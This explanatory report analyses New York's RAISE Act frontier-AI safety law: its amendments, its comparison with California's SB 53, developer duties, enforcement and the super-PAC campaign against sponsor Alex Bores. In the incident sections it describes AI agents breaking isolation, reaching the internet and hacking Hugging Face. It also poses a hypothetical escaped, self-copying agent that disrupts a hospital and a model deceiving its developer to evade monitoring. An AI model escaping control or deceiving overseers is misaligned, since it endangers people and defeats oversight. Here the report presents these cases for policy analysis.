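| Ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | Removed |
| Size of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Kept, with a lower casualty threshold |
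| What developers must report | Events that give evidence of a greater risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | Same as SB 53 | Weakened |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief | Kept |
| Content of the safety plan | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk, with tests "in detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics | Weakened: no standard of adequacy |
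| Oversight office | None | No new office | New office that can write rules and charges developers fees | Added |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Court order to stop a violation | Yes | No | No | Removed |
| Effective date | 90 days after signature | January 2026, in California | 1 January 2027 | Weakened: later start |

**The casualty threshold.** Halving the casualty threshold widened the law. An attack that killed 60 people would have fallen short under the June bill but meets the new threshold. Other changes to the definition narrowed it. The harm must now arise from a single incident, so four attacks that killed 30 people each no longer count, as they would have under the June bill. The amended text also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in similar form. But it is broader than the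 June bill in dropping the demanding test of the developer's responsibility when a human attacker causes the harm, a test that SB 53 also lacks.

The amended law's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many developers raise large sums from investors long before they sell much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which it believed was training large models with no revenue. The June bill could have imposed its full duties on such a company. Below the amended law's threshold, it would still have to publish a basic report on each frontier model and disclose critical safety incidents. The penalty clause in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that ignored these duties would face no fine under it.

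City & State points out that the revenue test also exempts Chinese developers with low revenues. One of Lapowsky's sources, with DeepSeek in mind, said that the governor had "let China off the hook". This may overstate what the June bill would have achieved, because its $100 million spending test applied to makers of distilled copies too. The revenue test also counts affiliates, so it would still cover a foreign developer that belonged to a large conglomerate.

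The new test will cover some models that the June bill would not have. The June bill applied to a model only if its final training run cost more than $100 million. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trained a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million, which becomes easier as computing gets cheaper, only the amended law would cover it.

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost many of the events that triggered it. Suppose a hacker steals a model's weights and could now strip out its safeguards against helping with bioweapons. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, the developer has to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The San Francisco Public Press calls this a change from early warning to "post-disaster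 documentation". Gounardes' communications director, Billy Richling, told the paper that his office had deliberately worded the theft clause to close a loophole in California's law, but Hochul's office insisted on the narrower wording.

The amended law still requires some early warnings. A developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if it causes even one injury, whether or not anyone expects a mass-casualty event. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. These warnings are mainly about models that misbehave, and almost none are about theft.

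The amended law removes both the deployment ban and the attorney general's power to seek a court order enforcing it. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one is still a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time. But the company wrote that promise and may rewrite it. The amended law bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model in New York only when the developer has no current disclosure statement on file with the new office.

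### The strongest law in the country, or a copy of a weaker one?

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said the deal had moved the bill beyond California's SB 53 and "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling", as some in the industry had claimed it was. The comparison with California, the only other state with such a law at the time, mostly holds. New York has a faster deadline, more demanding frameworks, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can write rules, but it lacks California's whistleblower chapter.

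The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California's SB 53 match its text by about 95%, and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that some AI safety advocates thought the amendments had watered the act down considerably. Critics mainly complain that the amendments removed the only clause that forbade dangerous conduct. The amendments also removed a second substantive rule, a requirement in the bill the Legislature passed in June for "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

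Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, explained why that loss matters when it argued against using SB 53 as a federal standard. Its central point was that SB 53 does not say how much protection is enough. A company could comply by publishing a framework that said, in effect, that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it did not think them important. If a company found a serious risk in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk. The law also gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The group considered the June RAISE bill a better model because it required reasonable protections and prohibited unreasonable risks.

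Most of this now applies to New York too. The words "in detail" make an empty framework harder to defend, but a company could still describe a weak policy in detail. The new office partly addresses the group's complaint that SB 53 cannot adapt, because the office can write rules and may add reporting and publication requirements. But it has no clear authority to set a minimum level of safety, and the law still requires no audit. The defence of SB 53's approach is that publicity gives companies some incentive to take precautions, since few would want to announce that they ignore bioweapons, and the law punishes those that lie about their precautions. That defence is reasonable for companies that care about their reputation, but much weaker for a company under commercial pressure that relaxes its framework shortly before a release, which the law allows if the company publishes the change with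 a justification within 30 days.

Descriptions of the amendment depended heavily on what it was compared with. When Hochul signed it in March, MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) treated it as an expansion because it created reporting and registration duties, but the same bill abolished the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's side had insisted on following California and that the sponsors had failed to persuade them otherwise, but that he would try again. The law's content fits the dilution hypothesis, since a frontier safety law survived with weaker duties and smaller penalties. But the known pressure for dilution came from investors, trade groups and a governor who wanted to match California, not from advocates for children.

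### Who opposed the bill and later praised it?

The law that AI companies praised differed from the bill the Legislature had passed. Their own statements only partly support the claim that they fought the RAISE Act and then endorsed it.

After the signing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the New York Times that the company still preferred one national standard but that having both New York and California on board was "a big step in the right direction", as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The evidence that OpenAI had opposed the June bill is indirect. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, which attacked the bill, but an executive's donation is not a company position. Reports on the fight do not quote OpenAI asking for a veto.

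Anthropic has the more consistent record. It was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It also welcomed the New York law and told the Times that similar legislation in two large states was good for policy. Its requests in Albany after it registered there in July are not public, so its support for the amended law does not show whether it would have accepted the deployment ban.

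Google and Meta are harder to place. Both lobbied on the bill, and the main reports of the signing quote neither of them.

Tech:NYC got roughly what it had requested. According to Dayen, one of its representatives told the Times before the signing that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law. Afterwards, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul.

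The clearest change of tone came from American Innovators Network, the Andreessen Horowitz-backed group that had demanded a veto. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, executive director Vanessa Day said the group shared the act's intent and appreciated Hochul's amendments. She did not endorse the act, because she still feared that small developers would have to navigate a patchwork of state rules. That worry has little to do with this law, which reserves its main duties and all its fines for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

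## What must AI developers do under the law from January 2027?

From 1 January 2027, Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law will require every developer of a frontier model to publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers will also have to register, publish and follow a safety plan, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and help pay for the office that oversees them.

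Guides from before the chapter amendment can mislead about dates and duties. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law-firm note, gives 1 July 2027 as the start date and describes an audit duty that legislators had removed before the bill passed. Notes that give March 2026 follow the June bill, but legislators struck out that start date in the chapter amendment printed by the New York State Senate.

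### Who has to comply

A developer's duties depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its annual revenue. Three invented companies serve as examples. Alder has $2 billion in annual revenue and has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Birch has trained a model of the same size but has only $300 million in revenue. Cedar has trained only smaller models.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
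|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Include risk assessments in that report | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
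| Register and pay a share of the office's costs | Yes | No | No |
| Face fines under the article | Yes | No | No |

News reports sometimes leave out smaller developers like Birch. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) correctly adds that smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

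Birch could become a large developer without changing its models. The revenue test also counts revenue from companies that control Birch, that Birch controls, or that share an owner with it, so a parent company with $250 million in revenue of its own would put Birch over the $500 million threshold. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so if Birch's own revenue first passes $500 million during 2027, its full duties begin in January 2028.

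Cedar has no duties under the article, regardless of its wealth or how dangerous its models are. It would become a frontier developer as soon as it began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26 operations, because the definition includes developers that have only started such a run. Downloading another developer's frontier model and training it a little further would probably not bring Cedar under the law, since the definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. This is arguable, though, because the computing total for a model includes later fine-tuning.

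The article applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts both academic research at the state's accredited universities and the state's academic computing consortium, Empire AI.

### The framework and the transparency report

Alder's frontier AI framework must explain in detail:

- how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice
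- the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and how it tests for them
- the safeguards it applies once it has the test results
- how it reviews those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- when it updates the framework, and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report
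- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how its internal governance makes sure that staff carry all this out
- how it handles risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight

Alder chooses what goes in its framework. It might set its highest threshold at a model that can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without human help, and promise not to release such a model until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. It could also set the threshold much higher or promise much less. Either way, it must keep its promises and review the framework at least once a year.

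The transparency report is due before or at release. Birch's report needs only basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Alder must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. Either company can put all this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model, so a company with thorough system cards may have little extra to write.

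Both companies may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

Alder needs no transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, because the article defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else. It must instead send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule that the state accepts. These summaries matter because frontier companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

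### What counts as a critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits one of four descriptions:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour

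The $1 billion threshold for property damage covers both physical and intangible property, but not a fall in share value. If news of an incident cut Alder's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count.

An incident in July 2026 is a useful test of these definitions. According to Narayan, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

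If the law had been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report this incident. Unless the hack hurt somebody or caused enormous damage, only the fourth description could apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents broke out of their isolation without deceiving anyone, or that the incident was part of a hacking test. The state could reply that the company designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. Nobody knows how a court would decide, which is a problem because companies must apply the definition within three days.

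### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose Alder is testing an unreleased model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself.

| Time | What happens | What Alder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | Engineers find that the agent has copied itself to outside servers and they cannot stop it | Nothing yet, because nobody is hurt |
| Monday, 20:00 | The agent's activity shuts down a hospital's computers | Still nothing, as far as Alder knows |
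| Tuesday, 09:00 | The hospital tells Alder that a patient got the wrong dose during the shutdown and is seriously ill. The computers are still down | Both the 24-hour and the 72-hour clocks start |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | Other patients remain in danger | Deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority |
| Thursday, 15:00 | Alder's investigators confirm that the agent caused the shutdown | No new deadline |
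| Friday, 09:00 | | Deadline for reporting to the state's AI office |

The hospital's call is enough to start the 72-hour clock, since either a determination or a reasonable belief starts it. Alder might argue that the two triggers are alternatives and that it may count from Thursday's confirmation. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading because it would make the second trigger pointless.

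Developers have 24 hours to report an emergency, starting when they find that somebody could soon die or be badly hurt because of a critical safety incident. They must notify an authority suited to the event, such as the police. Telling only the state's AI office might not be enough.

The worst gap is on Monday, because the 24-hour duty applies to critical safety incidents, and an escaped agent is normally not one until somebody is hurt. On a plain reading, Alder could watch its agent threaten a hospital for a whole day, and this article would not require it to warn anyone. It would have had to report earlier if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Other laws might require a warning, and most companies would presumably call the hospital anyway.

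The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but the article does not require it to. If the agent had belonged to Birch, the deadlines would have been the same, but Birch would have faced no fine for missing them. If it had belonged to Cedar, Cedar would have had nothing to report.

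### What stays confidential

New Yorkers will be able to read the frameworks and transparency reports, minus whatever the companies remove, but not the incident reports. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the codified text, exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, even after the state passes them to another agency. The exemption also covers summaries of the risks of internal use, though the clause appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to the section on frameworks, but the duty to send these summaries is in the section on reporting.

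From 2028 the state's AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. The article does not require the office to publish the report. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, the office may struggle to say anything useful without identifying the company.

Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because a company is more likely to describe a security failure candidly if rivals and attackers will not see the report. But it also prevents outside researchers from learning from the incident or checking whether the state responded well. Other governments can still learn from the incident, because the office may share reports with them. Narayan suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

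Members of the public can report incidents too, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's.

### How much a violation costs

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

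For Alder, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue, or a little over four hours of revenue. If Alder missed the deadline, lied about the incident and broke its framework, and a court treated these as three violations, the fines could reach $7 million, or 0.35% of revenue. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a first fine could not exceed 0.2% of revenue.

The penalty for failing to register is lower still. After a hearing, the state's AI office can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, plus any fees the company owes. The attorney general could probably seek the larger fine too, because the registration statement is one of the documents the article requires companies to file.

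Fines of this size will not change the decisions of a company that expects a new model to earn billions. Bad publicity, or an investigation that occupies senior staff for months, would probably worry it more. The article creates no private right to sue, so the patient could not sue Alder for filing its report late. But the article leaves existing rights alone, so the patient could still sue over the injury, and Alder could argue that somebody else was responsible.

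### Who will enforce it

The new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law's January 2027 start, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

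DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January or stop developing, deploying and operating frontier models in the state. They must file a statement giving their names and addresses, three contacts, and their owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has held a stake of 5% or more in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least 50%. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

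Bot Mutiny complains that the portal is behind a login and that the state has named no registered company. The names should become public, because the article requires DIGIT to publish a list of large developers that have filed. The list will not include companies that should have registered but did not. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson gave no specifics when asked what action the state would take against those companies.

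Registered companies will pay DIGIT's running costs. The article requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't set an amount or specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million a year, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation. These payments partly answer the objection that the June bill gave the state a technical law and no money to enforce it. But they cover the cost of administering the article and don't fund the attorney general's lawyers.

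Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce the state's chatbot laws, including the limits on features for children. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and EconoTimes reports that hiring is under way.

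In New York, the same lawyers will handle catastrophic risk and child safety. They may gain technical knowledge from chatbot cases that helps them question frontier developers. But parents will complain about chatbots, while a company that quietly ignores its own safety framework may leave no visible victim. If the lawyers' unit stays small, it could neglect frontier developers even though the law is intact.

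New York's frontier law has no whistleblower section, but the attorney general has another way to hear about hidden violations. In September, according to Spangler, her office issued an alert about a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

DIGIT may get technical help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched on the day the portal opened, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. SUNY, the state university system, wants the centre to do basic research on AI safety, security and transparency. Chip Dispatch reports that it will also evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Article 44-B gives the centre no power to demand a model to test, so its evaluations will depend on what companies release or agree to share.

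### What the law cannot compel

Suppose Alder's framework states, in detail, that it will release models able to help with bioweapons as long as customers accept its terms of service. Alder tests a model, finds that it gives such help, publishes an accurate summary and releases it the same day. Alder has complied, because the article sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't require anyone's approval before a release. It doesn't require an independent audit either, although Illinois has added audits to a similar law. Alder must explain how it uses outside testers, but it could probably say that it rarely does.

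*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Holding developers to their commitments is the law's main strength. From January 2027, a company can be fined for breaking a voluntary promise that it could previously drop without violating any New York law aimed at such promises.

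The argument from speed is weaker, because a general standard can also adapt. The June bill's ban on "unreasonable" risk was vague, but it named no technology or test that could go out of date. Fining companies for broken promises also gives their lawyers a reason to promise less. The requirement for detail limits this only if somebody at DIGIT reads the frameworks closely and the attorney general is willing to argue that a vague framework does not comply.

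DIGIT can improve on some of this without the Legislature, because it can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The article's examples are information from after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and sending the frameworks to the office. A useful first rule would define how much detail "in detail" requires. Another could require follow-up reports, so that Alder would have to update its three-day-old account of the hospital incident.

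The most valuable rule would cover near misses, such as an escaped agent that has hurt nobody or a theft of weights that has not yet led to an attack. DIGIT's power to require more reporting is broad enough to support such a rule. Developers would object that legislators defined critical safety incidents narrowly and that an agency cannot widen the definition. DIGIT could answer that it was creating a separate report and leaving the definition alone. That seems the better argument, but the law provides only that the office "may consider" such requirements, and a court might read that phrase cautiously.

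DIGIT can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, provided they send the state copies of their reports. If the federal government adopted such a rule, companies would not have to write separate reports for the state.

A minimum safety level or a power to block releases would be much harder to fit into rules about reporting and publication. In September Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would probably need a new law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second act with independent audits and possible limits on computing power. Beginning in 2028, DIGIT can use the annual report to recommend its own changes.

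## Did the super-PAC campaign against the bill's sponsor work?

Alex Bores lost his race for Congress in June 2026, after a super PAC backed by AI investors spent about $8 million against him. But the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and the governor had signed the bill six months earlier. There is little sign that the campaign frightened other legislators away from AI safety.

### Choosing a target

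Leading the Future launched in August 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) names its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the method is to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and give money to allies in both parties. Leading the Future works through two more super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, and a nonprofit called Build American AI.

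The $100 million reported at launch was a commitment. The network had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

The super PAC's leaders, the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and the Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto, say they favour regulation as long as Congress writes it. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), they promise to back candidates committed to "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users and families. Such a framework would override state laws like New York's. At the launch, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, described the plan as throwing "obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation".

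Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Democrats outnumber Republicans there by seven to one, so the primary would in effect decide the seat.

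On 17 November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reports that Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI.

When the super PAC targeted Bores in November, the Legislature had passed the RAISE Act but Hochul had not yet signed it, as Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, and Gizmodo both noted that week. She signed it on 19 December, so in November the PAC could still hope to influence her decision. Later accounts sometimes wrongly describe the campaign as punishment for a law already on the books. Bores has said that the donors acted "after I passed the strongest AI safety law in the country".

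### Advertisements about Palantir

Bores expected the attacks to have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article, and he was right. Think Big's advertisements attacked him over the job he held before entering politics at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the federal immigration authorities. Bores says he quit during Trump's first term because of Palantir's work for those authorities. The advertisements did not mention AI safety, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In January Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one advertisement made false statements about his work, and the group refused to back down, according to City & State (2026).

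Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which one of its own donors, Lonsdale, co-founded.

Attacking Bores on a subject other than AI made tactical sense. In an NBC News poll that March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores wanted to regulate AI companies might have won him votes. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it was odd for these donors to invest in such a liberal district.

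After safety groups began spending on Bores's behalf, Leading the Future added a second charge. Vlasto said that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and the effective altruism movement, The Verge Today reports. Rival candidates took up the charge. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, told Bores in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". This charge was at least about AI companies, but it did not address whether frontier models need safety rules.

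Some of Bores's allies also avoided that question. On the day he became a target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, said the RAISE Act would protect people from deadly harms "including dangerous AI chatbots, which are already claiming young people's lives". The bill did not cover such deaths, because it dealt only with mass-casualty harms. This is a small example of the friendly form of carrying, in which an advocate uses children's deaths to promote a catastrophic-risk bill. In April a group of organisations urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. They cited rising costs, harm to children, jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few companies, but did not mention catastrophe.

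### The money on the other side

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs Public First, the rival network that wants stronger safeguards. He and his colleagues created it explicitly to counter Leading the Future, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, bought advertisements supporting Bores.

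Carson denies that Public First is Anthropic's tool. He says it had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic's gift, and told the Associated Press, "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out." Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that the money not be used on elections, but a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million.

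Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million for Bores. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. The threats came from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, not from OpenAI. Still, Larsen's statement is direct evidence that the attack brought Bores money he would not otherwise have had.

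Micah Lasher, the eventual winner, had neither network behind him. He was a fellow Assembly member who had worked for Nadler and later as Hochul's director of policy. Both endorsed him, as did former mayor Michael Bloomberg. According to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026), Bloomberg was the only funder of Stand For New York, a super PAC that spent $10 million on Lasher.

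### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of the spending on Bores range from about $2 million to nearly $30 million, mostly because they were made on different dates and count different groups. Super PACs must report large advertising purchases to the Federal Election Commission within a day or two, so readers can check the estimates against those filings.

| Source | Date (2026) | For Bores | Against Bores | What it counts |
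|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC | 14 February | | $1.22 million | Think Big since 1 January |
| Transformer | Early March | $0.60 million | $1.95 million | All spending reported so far |
| FEC | 10 June | | $6.47 million | Think Big since 1 January |
| Newsday | June, before the vote | Over $10 million | $7.6 million | Groups that Anthropic partly funds; Larsen's pledge is extra |
| NOTUS | 23 June | About $13 million | About $8 million | Public First's network and Leading the Future |
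| AInauten | 24 June | $19.26 million | $8.15 million | All AI-linked groups |
| Stan | 5 November | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | Public First and Leading the Future |

Spending against Bores reached $8.15 million by the end of the race, according to FEC data summarised in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Earlier totals differ for two reasons. Think Big's February filing, a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), omits the first purchase, $118,350 on 10 December 2025, because its running total restarts each January. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* includes that purchase, but its entries for 2026 up to 13 February come to $81,623 more than the filing. An entry for exactly that amount appears on both 4 and 13 February, so one is almost certainly a duplicate. Transformer's March total of $1.95 million seems to include the same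 error, which overstates it by about 4%.

The spending for Bores is harder to total because several groups supported him. According to Sledge's analysis of FEC records, the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores. Subtracting the $8.15 million spent against him leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches the estimate in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The remaining $6 million or so spent for him came from other groups, including Larsen's super PAC. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a figure of about $15 million for Public First, which matches neither count and may include some allied groups but not others.

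AI-linked groups spent a total of $27.4 million. West Side Spirit reports that all super PACs in the race spent $27 million, but that figure omits Bloomberg's $10 million. Including that money, outside groups spent at least $37 million. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

### From 11% to second place

In March the two networks gave Transformer very different polls. Public First's had Bores at 20%, Lasher at 19% and Schlossberg at 18%. Leading the Future's had Schlossberg at 23%, Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%. A poll for another candidate, the Trump critic George Conway, also put Bores at 11%. Each client had a reason to publish its own result. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* adds that prediction markets already gave Lasher a large lead.

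By May, an Emerson College poll showed Bores two points behind Lasher. Bores's campaign bought its first advertisements only on 11 May, according to AI Directory, so outside groups had paid for most of the publicity up to then.

On 23 June Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote. Bores came second, with 34% according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026) and 35% according to AInauten's summary. Schlossberg received 10.8%. The Information puts Lasher's margin over Bores at about 5,000 votes.

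### Did the money defeat Bores?

Bores lost to Lasher by 5,000 votes, so he would have tied if about 2,500 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. The $8 million of advertisements about Palantir quite possibly changed that many minds. NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race.

But the attack also made Bores better known. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin's group favours AI regulation, but the two March polls that put Bores at 11% make his claim plausible. Bores's spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, had expected that making AI regulation matter to voters would take "a lot of work",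 according to AIChief, and the PAC's attacks did some of it.

The attack advertisements may have put off some voters and made others aware of Bores. They also drew in donors like Larsen, whose money then let Leading the Future argue that Bores belonged to Anthropic. The spending figures do not show how large each effect was. On the day of the vote, The Verge Today asked whether even support from the safety-minded side of the industry might be a liability. If so, the $19 million spent for Bores helped him less than its size suggests.

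Lasher's advantages are enough to explain the result without Leading the Future. He had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor, along with $10 million of Bloomberg's money, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, writes that he was the expected winner. Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. When asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as an admission, saying "I think they know they were not responsible for it." But a group facing a hostile public has reason not to boast, so its failure to claim credit proves little. Most likely, the attack made Bores a serious contender but also hurt him with some voters.

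### Did it stop or weaken the law?

The campaign did not stop the law. It may have helped weaken it, but only through the threat of spending, because almost none of the money had been spent when Hochul struck her deal. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) shows that Think Big raised $5.5 million in 2025 but spent only $118,350 on campaigning, in a single purchase the day after Hochul sent the sponsors her near-copy of California's law. It spent about $2 million more while the Legislature was passing the chapter amendment, but the two sides had agreed on the amendment's main terms in December. More than two-thirds of the spending came after Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March.

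The threat of PAC spending could have influenced Hochul, who was facing re-election, before the PAC spent anything. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the PAC had scared her, but there is no firmer evidence. The PAC's effect is hard to isolate because investors who funded it were also paying for lobbying in Albany, and Hochul had other reasons to want a law like California's.

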